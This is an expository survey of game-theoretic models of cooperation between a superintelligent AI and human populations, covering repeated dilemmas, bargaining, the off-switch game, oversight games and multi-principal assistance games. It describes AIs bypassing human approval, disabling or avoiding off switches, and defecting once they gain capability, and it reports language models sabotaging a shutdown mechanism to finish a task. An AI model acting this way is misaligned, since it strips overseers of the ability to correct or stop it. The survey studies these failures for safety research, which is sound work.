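# Game-Theoretic Models of Cooperation Between a Superintelligent AI and Human Populations

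## The players, their payoffs and what counts as stable cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A small group of researchers uses it to model a situation that does not yet exist, in which billions of people live alongside a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. They study when the AI and the people would each have reason to keep cooperating.

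The models differ in the goals and capability they assume the AI has. Some describe an AI that serves people and has to find out what they want. Others describe a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those of the people it affects. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs of roughly human-level capability, allowing a wide margin above and below, and excludes any AI that could reliably overpower humanity. Its results therefore concern AIs that might lose a conflict with humans, and do not automatically apply to more powerful ones.

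Much of this work rests on the hope that humans and AI systems will both keep benefiting from cooperation, because AI systems depend on human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calls this hope mutualism, after the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners, but thinks it fails as AI grows more capable. Judging who is right requires a few tools, most of which predate the question by decades.

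In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves that player's goals. Assigning payoffs to an AI does not imply that it has feelings or is conscious. Mohseni identifies a population's preferences from what its members reliably do. For Salib and Goldstein, saying that an AI has goals means only that its actions tend to bring about certain states of the world. Even so, Clifton (2020) warns in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that some powerful systems may act on a messy collection of rules of thumb that no payoff function captures well.

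### One table, two games

Suppose the humans and the AI each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating means trading and leaving the other side's resources alone, while defecting means taking what one can. The humans' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

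If the AI cooperates, the humans get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the AI defects, they get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives them more in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. The payoffs are symmetric, so defecting is also dominant for the AI. Both defect and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested one in early 1950 on two colleagues, who played it a hundred times, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

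If both sides defect, neither can gain by switching alone, because its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The only equilibrium in this table is therefore worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

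Clifton distinguishes two reasons to defect. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, in this table 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector, 1 − 0 = 1. The prisoner's dilemma contains both. If exploiting a cooperator brought 2 instead of 5, perhaps because it destroyed what the cooperator was producing, greed would fall to −1 and fear would stay at 1. The result is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. It has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, mutual cooperation with 3 for each side and mutual defection with 1 for each side.

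Each player's best choice now depends on how much it trusts the other. A player who expects the other to cooperate with probability q gets an average payoff of 3q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from defecting. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when q is above one half. Two players who would both much rather cooperate can still both defect if each thinks the other has only a 40 percent chance of cooperating.

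*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) describes the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's model of the arrival of human-level AI as a game. For a while, each side could eliminate the other, although both would gain more from coexistence than from dominance. Totschnig concludes that humanity's best move is to surrender first if the probability that the AI is cooperative exceeds some moderate threshold. Mossakowski and Grass find the model far too static because it allows only attack and surrender and gives each side just one turn.

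The payoffs alone do not determine which of two equilibria the players reach. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) describe cooperation as the process by which many interdependent actors select an equilibrium. They argue that a superintelligence built to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback would probably cooperate poorly, because its deployment changes how everyone around it behaves.

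### Playing again tomorrow

Cooperation becomes possible even in the prisoner's dilemma if the two sides play repeatedly without a known last round. In this version, they keep the original payoff table, the one with the 5, and each side cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. How strongly this threat deters defection depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a player values the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period counts as 9 today.

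A player who always cooperates collects 3 now, 3δ next period, 3δ² after that, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects collects 5 now and then 1 in every later period, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 0.5. A patient player with δ = 0.9 gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting. At δ = 0.3, cooperating yields about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

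Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, though. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. Cooperation also unravels if both sides know which round is last. Neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round regardless, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The calculation also assumes that the injured side notices a defection and can still punish it.

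That last assumption matters most when one player is an AI that may outgrow its partner. The key payoff is the 1 that a defector earns in each period after cooperation ends. If the AI gets better at managing without people, this payoff could rise to P while its other payoffs stay the same. The AI would then cooperate only when δ is at least 2/(5 − P).

| What the AI earns per period once cooperation ends | Lowest discount factor at which it still cooperates |
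|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 | none below 1 |

An AI with δ = 0.9 stops cooperating when it can earn a little under 2.8 alone. Its patience and goal have not changed, but the punishment for defecting no longer leaves it much worse off.

### Delegating and bargaining

The two sides in the table have the same options. Much of the work on AI that serves people starts instead from delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent that may have other aims or better information. In the usual view of AI, as Mossakowski and Grass describe it, people are the principals, AI systems are the agents, and alignment is the effort to make the agents reliably pursue the principals' goals.

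Cooperation is harder to enforce when the principal has little information about what the agent does. Suppose an agent gains 2 by secretly pursuing an aim of its own and loses 8 if the principal finds out. Faithful work is at least as good for the agent when the chance of discovery is 25 percent or more. If the agent hides its actions well enough to reduce that chance to 10 percent, the loss has to rise to 20 for faithful work to be as good. A principal who cannot follow what the agent does may have no penalty large enough. This problem does not arise if the agent wants what the principal wants, which is the attraction of addressing it through the AI's goals rather than through supervision.

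Where the AI has goals of its own and both sides can gain from a deal, several authors use bargaining theory to predict how the two will divide the gains. In the standard solution, due to John Nash, the parties settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails.

Suppose humans and the AI have 10 units to divide. If they had never met, humans would have 4 and the AI would have 2, which is the no-interaction baseline. If a failed negotiation returns both sides to this baseline, the disagreement point is also 4 and 2. They then split the 4 units of surplus evenly, so humans end up with 6 and the AI with 4.

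Now suppose a breakdown would leave humans with 0 and the AI with 4, because the AI would take the land and energy humans live on or outbid them for it. The surplus over the disagreement point is 6, and splitting it equally gives humans 3 and the AI 7. Humans are right to accept this deal, since they would otherwise get nothing, but they are still worse off than if the AI had never existed. Mohseni bases his argument on this gap. Bargaining guarantees each party its disagreement payoff, which can be lower than what the party had before.

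For Mohseni, this does not require formal negotiation, only that each side's conduct affects the other's payoff and that the division of resources reflects what would happen if cooperation stopped. A side moves the disagreement point in its favour through leverage, the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to impose a loss on it.

### When one player is a superintelligence

Textbook games assume that the players don't change, but a superintelligence may become more powerful during the game, which weakens its promises. This is a commitment problem, the inability to make a promise today that one will still have reason to keep later. Mohseni takes from the theory of war the point that a declining party may prefer to act while it still can rather than rely on such a promise. Clifton expects that machines able to modify themselves, or to verify parts of one another's inner workings,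 will change which commitments are credible. This could also make some promises more credible than any that people can make.

An AI also differs from a human player in that it can copy itself. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an AI less intelligent than a human can do this instantly. A human faction has to persuade people to join, while an AI needs only hardware to add copies, and switching off one copy does not remove the AI from the game.

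Equilibrium reasoning usually assumes that each side can think through the other's options about equally well. But a superintelligence may predict people far better than they predict it, and so choose its strategy already knowing how they will respond. The human-compatible equilibrium is a solution designed for an AI that can predict people and commit first. Mossakowski and Grass add that people can no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses human capabilities. In the repeated game above, that would remove the threat of punishment.

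The other "player" is billions of people who make separate choices. Each person may gain if others resist the AI but still prefer not to take on the burden personally. Yet most models give humanity a single strategy and a single payoff. Salib and Goldstein defend this by pointing out that the classic models of war treat nation-states as single players. They think treating the AI as one player may not even be a simplification, because millions of copies with identical goals that can coordinate act as one decision-maker. This argument is reasonable for exact copies but weakens as developers modify the copies and their goals drift apart.

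Modeling each side as a single player hides more on the human side. Salib and Goldstein themselves observe that the company that shuts down a misaligned AI enjoys the benefit, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. A model with one human player adds the benefit and the risk together, and can miss that most of the risk falls on people who didn't make the decision. Such a model can also credit humans with bargaining power that no actual group has. Mohseni treats each population as one party for most of his results but lets human groups differ in one of them. He finds that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the goods.

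### What "stable" means

Authors in this literature call cooperation stable in different senses, and the same arrangement can pass one test and fail another.

Cooperation is usually called stable when it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation meets this definition in the assurance game, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if both players are patient enough. The definition assumes fixed payoffs, so it doesn't cover what happens when they change.

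Stability under growth requires cooperation to survive as the AI becomes more capable. Mohseni says that a mutualism persists along a path of rising capability if both sides stay above their no-interaction baselines at every point on it. An arrangement can be stable at one level of capability without being stable under growth. In the repeated game, cooperation with the patient AI is an equilibrium with room to spare while the AI earns 1 alone, but it has ended by the time the AI earns 2.8. Mohseni's version is stricter, because a deal that both sides keep honouring also fails if it leaves people worse off than they were before AI, as the 3-to-7 split does.

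Evolutionary stability applies to a population of AI systems rather than a single one. A population of aligned systems is stable in this sense if less aligned variants cannot spread when they are rare. In a simple model, AI variants meet in random pairs, play one round, and multiply in proportion to their payoffs. With the prisoner's dilemma table, a rare defector earns 5 while the cooperators around it earn 3, so defection spreads. With the assurance table, a rare defector earns 2 while the cooperators earn 3, so defection dies out. Defectors take over in the assurance game only if they already make up more than half the population.

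In this model, the mix of AI systems changes because some variants leave more copies, so cooperation can disappear from a population even if no individual AI changes its strategy. Mohseni worries about the case in which variants that keep more resources spread faster. An AI that leaves something for people is then at a disadvantage against one that leaves nothing, and it persists only if monitors, developers or customers reliably penalize AIs that keep everything.

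## The off-switch game: when an AI lets a human stop it

An AI that shared its principal's goals would not need penalties to keep it faithful, but it would still have to learn what those goals are. People can rarely write down everything they care about, so an AI may pursue a slightly wrong version of what they want and resist anyone who tries to stop it. Even without a survival instinct, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it cannot achieve that goal once it is switched off.

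In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled when an AI that serves a person would leave that person able to stop it. They put no limit on the AI's capability, and suggest that at the extreme the two players could represent the human race and all AI systems.

### A shared payoff that only the human knows

The off-switch game is a kind of assistance game, in which a human and an AI receive the same payoff but only the human knows how much each outcome is worth. The AI starts with probabilities for what those values might be and learns from what the human does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the version of assistance games that most later work uses. It makes the human a player, which gives her a reason to teach the AI what she values, whereas earlier work by Alan Fern and colleagues had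 treated her as part of the AI's environment.

In one example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The AI watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The AI concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the AI makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the AI's, and her only reason to do so is that they share the payoff.

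This works because the human and the AI interpret her choice the same way. The calculation assumes that they follow a joint plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow one.

Good joint plans are also hard to compute. Most early experiments gave the AI at most about ten possible goals to choose among, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about 10^400. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives learning methods for both players that approach a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best joint plan's reward. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

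### What deferring is worth

In the off-switch game, the AI is considering one action, worth U to the human. She knows U, but the AI doesn't. The AI moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing her; switch itself off; or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting for her to allow it or press the off switch. Each cell in the table below holds one number because both sides receive the same payoff.

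| | Human allows the action | Human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|
| AI defers | U | 0 |
| AI acts at once | U | U |
| AI switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if it is negative, so deferring yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The AI must choose before it knows U, so it compares expected values under its beliefs, written E. Acting is worth E[U] and switching itself off is worth 0, so without the human it can get at most max(E[U], 0). Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

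Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives it information about U, and it loses nothing by waiting.

Suppose the AI thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting at once is worth the average, 10. U has a 60 percent chance of being positive, in which case it averages 30, and a 40 percent chance of being negative, in which case it averages −20. Deferring keeps the gains and replaces the losses with 0, so it is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 is the expected harm that the human prevents.

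Deferring is a Nash equilibrium if the human allows only good actions. In another, worse equilibrium, the AI acts at once because it expects her to switch it off whatever it proposed. She never gets to choose, so she couldn't gain by changing her plan. The derivation rules out this equilibrium by assuming that she would decide sensibly if the AI deferred.

Her decision also has to depend on U. If the switch tripped at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 5, and the AI would do better to act.

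### Human error and AI certainty

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Always deciding correctly yields 18, and always deciding wrongly yields −8, because she would then block every good action and allow every bad one. Deferring is worth

18(1 − ε) − 8ε = 18 − 26ε.

This falls below 10 once ε exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. The AI then acts without asking, for the human's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

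A fixed error rate lowers the value of deferring more than the model in "The Off-Switch Game" does, because people in that model mostly err when little is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random decisions. At β = 10, she misjudges an action worth 5 about 38 percent of the time, but one worth 40 only about 2 percent of the time. In the example above, she would be wrong in about 14 percent of cases and deferring would be worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 under a fixed error rate of 14 percent.

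How much error the AI tolerates depends on how unsure it is about U. Acting is worth 10 on average in every row below, but the AI's beliefs about U become narrower from each row to the next.

| What the AI believes about U | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|
| between −40 and 60 | 18 | 0.31 |
| between −20 and 40 | 13.3 | 0.20 |
| between −5 and 25 | 10.4 | 0.04 |
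| exactly 10 | 10 | 0 |

An AI that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the human. If she never makes mistakes, deferring to her is worth the same as acting, but if she might make one, acting is better.

A more capable AI might have less reason to defer to humans. An AI that learns more about people is less uncertain about U, and people may make more mistakes when they judge proposals they barely understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information in their game. With other sources, an AI might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

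In simulations, making an AI more uncertain than the evidence warranted led it to defer more readily but produce less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The AI will also stop deferring if asking reduces the payoff too much. In the example, it would stop asking even a perfect human if each request reduced the payoff by more than 8.

Later work relaxed the assumptions about human error. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, allow any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and show that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis treats an irrational human as trying to minimise her own payoff. They instead treat her as rational within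 cognitive limits and let the AI learn from her stated preferences. When she is not fully rational, the AI stays under her control only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her payoff rather than producing a single best guess.

Benavoli and colleagues also point out that developers can make people look less rational than they are. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick differently the next time, and the AI then takes her for an unreliable judge. In the example, this raises the AI's estimate of ε, although she has made no mistake.

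### When the AI has the wrong model

The inequality uses the AI's own beliefs, which may be wrong. An AI that mistakenly believes U is between 5 and 105 sees no possibility of harm. It would interpret a pressed switch as a human error, and any chance of such an error would be enough reason to bypass the human. People most need the switch when the AI's model is wrong, and the theorem gives no protection then.

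*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this problem with a game. The AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the AI values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the AI takes the risky action whatever the human says. The action is actually worth −50 in half of these cases, or 5 percent of the time, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected payoff is negative even if everything else goes well.

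Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects more from continuing than from obeying. If programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it does anything else. This yields 1 in 90 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the problem returns if the AI can avoid situations where the human could press the switch.

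Carey also tried rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a working AI shut itself down. A reward that exactly offsets what the AI would lose works if avoiding the switch carries a small penalty, but fails if the AI gains slightly by avoiding it. Carey concludes that developers should aim for a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

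That is a stronger requirement than uncertainty about payoffs, and some recent proposals take a similar approach. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments in which AI systems can shut down or tamper with their own reward. It proves that maximising a single reward cannot satisfy five standard criteria for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction and shutdown) in every such environment. It instead proposes strictly ranking separate goals, with safety above the task. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. A ranking removes the incentive to trade safety for performance, but developers still have to specify the top goals correctly, so Carey's objection applies to those as well.

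Even a correct model does not guarantee that an AI will obey. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game obeys shutdown requests under four demanding conditions, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the human observes.

### When both sides have private information

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared payoff and the rational human but lets each side see only part of the situation. In one example, the human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

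| Payoff if the code runs | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, the human refuses on version 1.0, where running unknown code has an average payoff of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is 2. The expected payoff is 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and defers only on new code. No other pair of strategies does as well. Even an AI that serves a perfectly rational human should therefore sometimes act without asking her.

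Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human sees everything the AI sees, and that the AI never needs to defer if it sees everything the human sees. A superintelligence that could observe almost everything people know would therefore have little reason to defer to them.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the file game, the system runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or B, again with all combinations equally likely.

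| Payoff if the code runs | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the AI should defer on both types. She then allows the code only on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the full version number, the AI should run type A without asking and defer only on type B. She can then infer from a request that the code is type B, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two. This blocks only the code with the −5 payoff, and the expected payoff is 4/3. If the AI still deferred on both types, she couldn't tell them apart and the expected payoff would be 7/6.

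Some AIs should defer less when they have less information. More communication can also reduce deference if it is still limited. In one family of games, letting the AI send one additional message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. If the AI can report everything it observes, always deferring is optimal again. This favours AI systems that can explain themselves fully, although a superintelligence may know more than any person could take in.

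These examples prove that such cases can exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. In all of them, the AI bypasses the human because doing so raises her expected payoff. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff could still do real damage, they argue, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what people care about.

Their best strategies also assume that the human understands what a request implies. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what happens if she doesn't. A warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse. The robot's sensors show that it will collapse, but the operator can't see this and puts the risk at 30 percent. By her estimate, the proposal is worth 0.7 × 430 −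 0.3 × 840 = 49 on average, so she would approve it. Because the robot expects her to approve and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, it goes ahead without asking, and the shelf collapses.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the human stops it and the failure disappears. Without that understanding, she would intervene only once she put the risk above about 34 percent. Over repeated rounds, watching shelves collapse might raise her estimate past that threshold. The robot could also keep asking while she ignores it, giving up 100 now so that she takes the warning seriously next time.

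*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a repeated version of the game in which the AI decides whether to act or ask while the human decides whether to trust or check. It shows that extra autonomy that benefits the AI cannot make the human worse off if the payoffs meet two conditions. The main one is that a single shared function tracks what each side gains by changing its own behaviour, and the other concerns the burden of asking. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the two roles in tasks that used software tools, and safety violations fell. Because a model played the overseer, the test doesn't show that people would learn to check at the right moments.

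### An AI that already has the human's goal

All of these models assume that the human has a payoff for the AI to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that some human values may be impossible to rank on a common scale. An AI can be unsure which payoff function a person has without considering that she may have none. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) warns that when there are several humans, each may mislead the AI to get a better result.

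The models also assume that the AI's goal is to maximize the human's payoff, which today's training does not ensure. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which several leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

The result changes if the AI does not share the human's goal. Suppose U is again between −40 and 60, but the AI gets 10 whenever the action goes ahead, regardless of U. The human would allow the action 60 percent of the time, so the AI expects 6 from deferring and 10 from acting without her permission. It therefore bypasses her, and her average payoff falls from 18 to 10. Its uncertainty about U makes no difference, because it gains nothing from a higher U. Deferring would be better for the AI only if bypassing the switch reduced its payoff by more than 4. People would need the power to impose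 that penalty, and they may lose it as the AI becomes more powerful.

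## One AI serving many people who want different things

In the off-switch game, the AI serves one human. A superintelligence would affect billions of people whose wishes conflict, so it could not satisfy everyone. Someone has to decide how much each person's payoff counts, and each person then has a reason to influence the result.

Fickinger and colleagues model an AI serving several people as a multi-principal assistance game. Each human has a private payoff function, which the AI must infer from their behaviour. The AI has no goals of its own and maximises a combination of the humans' payoffs, usually their sum. A single human gains by teaching the AI honestly, but someone in a group may not, because the AI aims for the best total while each person wants the best result for themselves.

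### A reason to mislead the AI

Three people share a household robot. Each of them cooks one dish while the robot watches. The robot then cooks whichever dish most of them made, breaking ties at random, and serves it to everyone. The table shows what each dish is worth to each person.

| | Curry | Pasta | Stew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chloe | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
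| Total | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If all three cook their favourites, the dishes tie and Ana can expect (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.33, from the robot's meal. If she cooks pasta instead, pasta wins and she gets 0.4. Chloe loses more than Ana and Ben together gain, so the expected total falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

Cooking pasta isn't always Ana's best choice, though. If Chloe had made curry, Ana would have done best by making curry too. Ana therefore has no dominant strategy and has to guess what the others will do.

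Changing the decision rule generally can't remove every incentive to mislead an AI that serves many people. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently studied rules that choose one of three or more outcomes from what people report. They proved that if people may have any preferences, the only such rule that always makes honesty each person's best strategy, whatever others report, is a dictatorship, in which one person's report determines the outcome. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that involve chance. Fickinger and colleagues apply both results to AI by treating each person's demonstration of what they want as a vote. If people care little about the demonstration itself, any AI that learns from several of them must ignore all but one person, consider only two outcomes, choose at random between rules of these kinds, or give someone a reason to mislead it.

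Economists usually escape the theorem by restricting preferences or by charging people for the effect their reports have on others. Fickinger and colleagues, in a follow-up paper later in 2020, use neither approach, because preferences over real tasks rarely have a simple shape and their setting has no payments. They also reject the hope that the best lie will be too hard to work out, because they have an algorithm that finds it quickly for one widely used family of learning methods.

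They tested an earlier version of this algorithm on a simulated robot in a small grid that learns from two people. One person did best by giving an honest demonstration when the other had similar tastes and a dishonest one when the other did not. Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by feeding it extreme examples.

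### Making honesty worthwhile

So far, Ana has gained nothing directly from her own cooking. If she also eats what she cooks, making pasta gives her 0.1 less than making curry. Being honest and making curry then yields 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and making pasta to mislead the robot yields 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she makes curry.

Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people obtain enough of their payoff through their own actions. They write β for the weight a person gives to the direct results of a demonstration, relative to what the AI does afterwards. If payoffs are whole numbers no larger than M, honesty is a dominant strategy under any rule once β is greater than M. This is because a dishonest choice lowers a person's direct payoff by at least 1, which counts as more than M after weighting, and can raise their payoff from the AI's action by at most M.

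Smaller weights also help. When three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and each person's payoffs sum to 1, a person can gain by misreporting only if their second choice is worth more than a third. One third of all possible preferences meet this condition when β is 0. When β is 1, as in Ana's case, only one ninth of preferences make a profitable lie possible. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would not have been harmed if the pranksters had been writing from their work accounts.

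This remedy weakens as the AI becomes more capable. If the robot cooks two dinners, Ana gets 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 by being honest and 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 by misleading it, so she goes back to making pasta. A superintelligence would produce far more than people do for themselves, which makes β tiny. People would then risk little by giving a false demonstration and could gain a lot. The theorem would apply unless the AI learned what people want from evidence they don't control.

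The AI may also learn too little from honest demonstrations. Curry has the highest total in the table, but the robot sees only three different favourites, so it can't tell that curry is best overall. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting a person enjoy an action only the first time they choose it, so that they work down their list and reveal the whole ranking. In the worst case, their method's total still falls short of the best possible total by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

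### People who disagree about the facts

People who share an AI may also disagree about what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks which policies for a shared AI are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another. He proves that the common approach of maximising a fixed weighted sum of the owners' payoffs is not enough to find these policies when the owners' beliefs differ. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that fixed weights are enough when everyone has the same beliefs.

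In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the robot will see a red one and Bob is 90 percent sure it will see a green one. A robot that gives their payoffs equal, fixed weights always cuts the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a payoff of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

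Critch's theorem requires the AI to multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1. The AI then gives Alice the whole cake, because that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and sharing scores 20. If each had been only 60 percent sure, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, giving Alice everything would score 18, and the AI would still share. In effect, the AI settles a bet between its owners, but only when they disagree strongly enough to want one.

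Over many observations, the shift can become extreme. For example, two states might jointly own an AI that starts by giving their wishes equal weight. If each year one state gives an 80 percent probability to what then happens and the other gives it 50 percent, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. After ten years it is about 110 to 1, and the AI almost ignores the worse forecaster's wishes.

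Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) restate the theorem in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and build a simple agent, which they observe settling such bets. They call the result counterintuitive, since being right about the world does not obviously entitle anyone to a larger say in what should be done with it. The theorem shows that owners who refuse to let the weights shift turn down a deal that each of them prefers at the time of signing. It does not imply that good forecasters deserve a larger say.

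### Would the loser still accept it?

Alice and Bob both like the bet before they see the cake. When the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would much rather renegotiate for half. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) acknowledges that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. The humans therefore face a commitment problem with each other, even though the AI has no goals of its own.

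How large a bet the robot can carry out depends on what the loser would get by blocking it. Suppose either owner can block the robot after seeing the cake, and both would then get 12. When the cake is red, the robot has to leave Bob at least 12. It does best for Alice by sharing the cake with probability 0.6 and otherwise giving her all of it, which is worth 24 to her on average. Before they see the colour, each of them now expects 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 12 = 22.8, which is less than 27 but more than the 20 they would get from always sharing. If blocking the robot also gave each of them 20, no bet would hold, because the loser would block anything worse than sharing.

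A superintelligence could enforce the original deal, because Bob could not stop it. But Bob may want an off switch to correct the AI's mistakes, which would also let him escape a bet he has lost. Having the switch may be worth accepting the smaller bet.

Critch lists further gaps in the theorem. It doesn't identify a division that both sides would agree to, since "serve Alice and ignore Bob" is also Pareto-optimal. It assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees, but in practice Alice might suspect that Bob knows something she doesn't and give him some of her weight in exchange for it. Each side may also exaggerate what it could get elsewhere or misstate its beliefs, which brings back the honesty problem. Critch still thinks the work is worth pursuing, because two nations that can't agree on how to share a powerful AI may each race to build their own, with less time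 to make it safe.

### Several principals bidding for one agent

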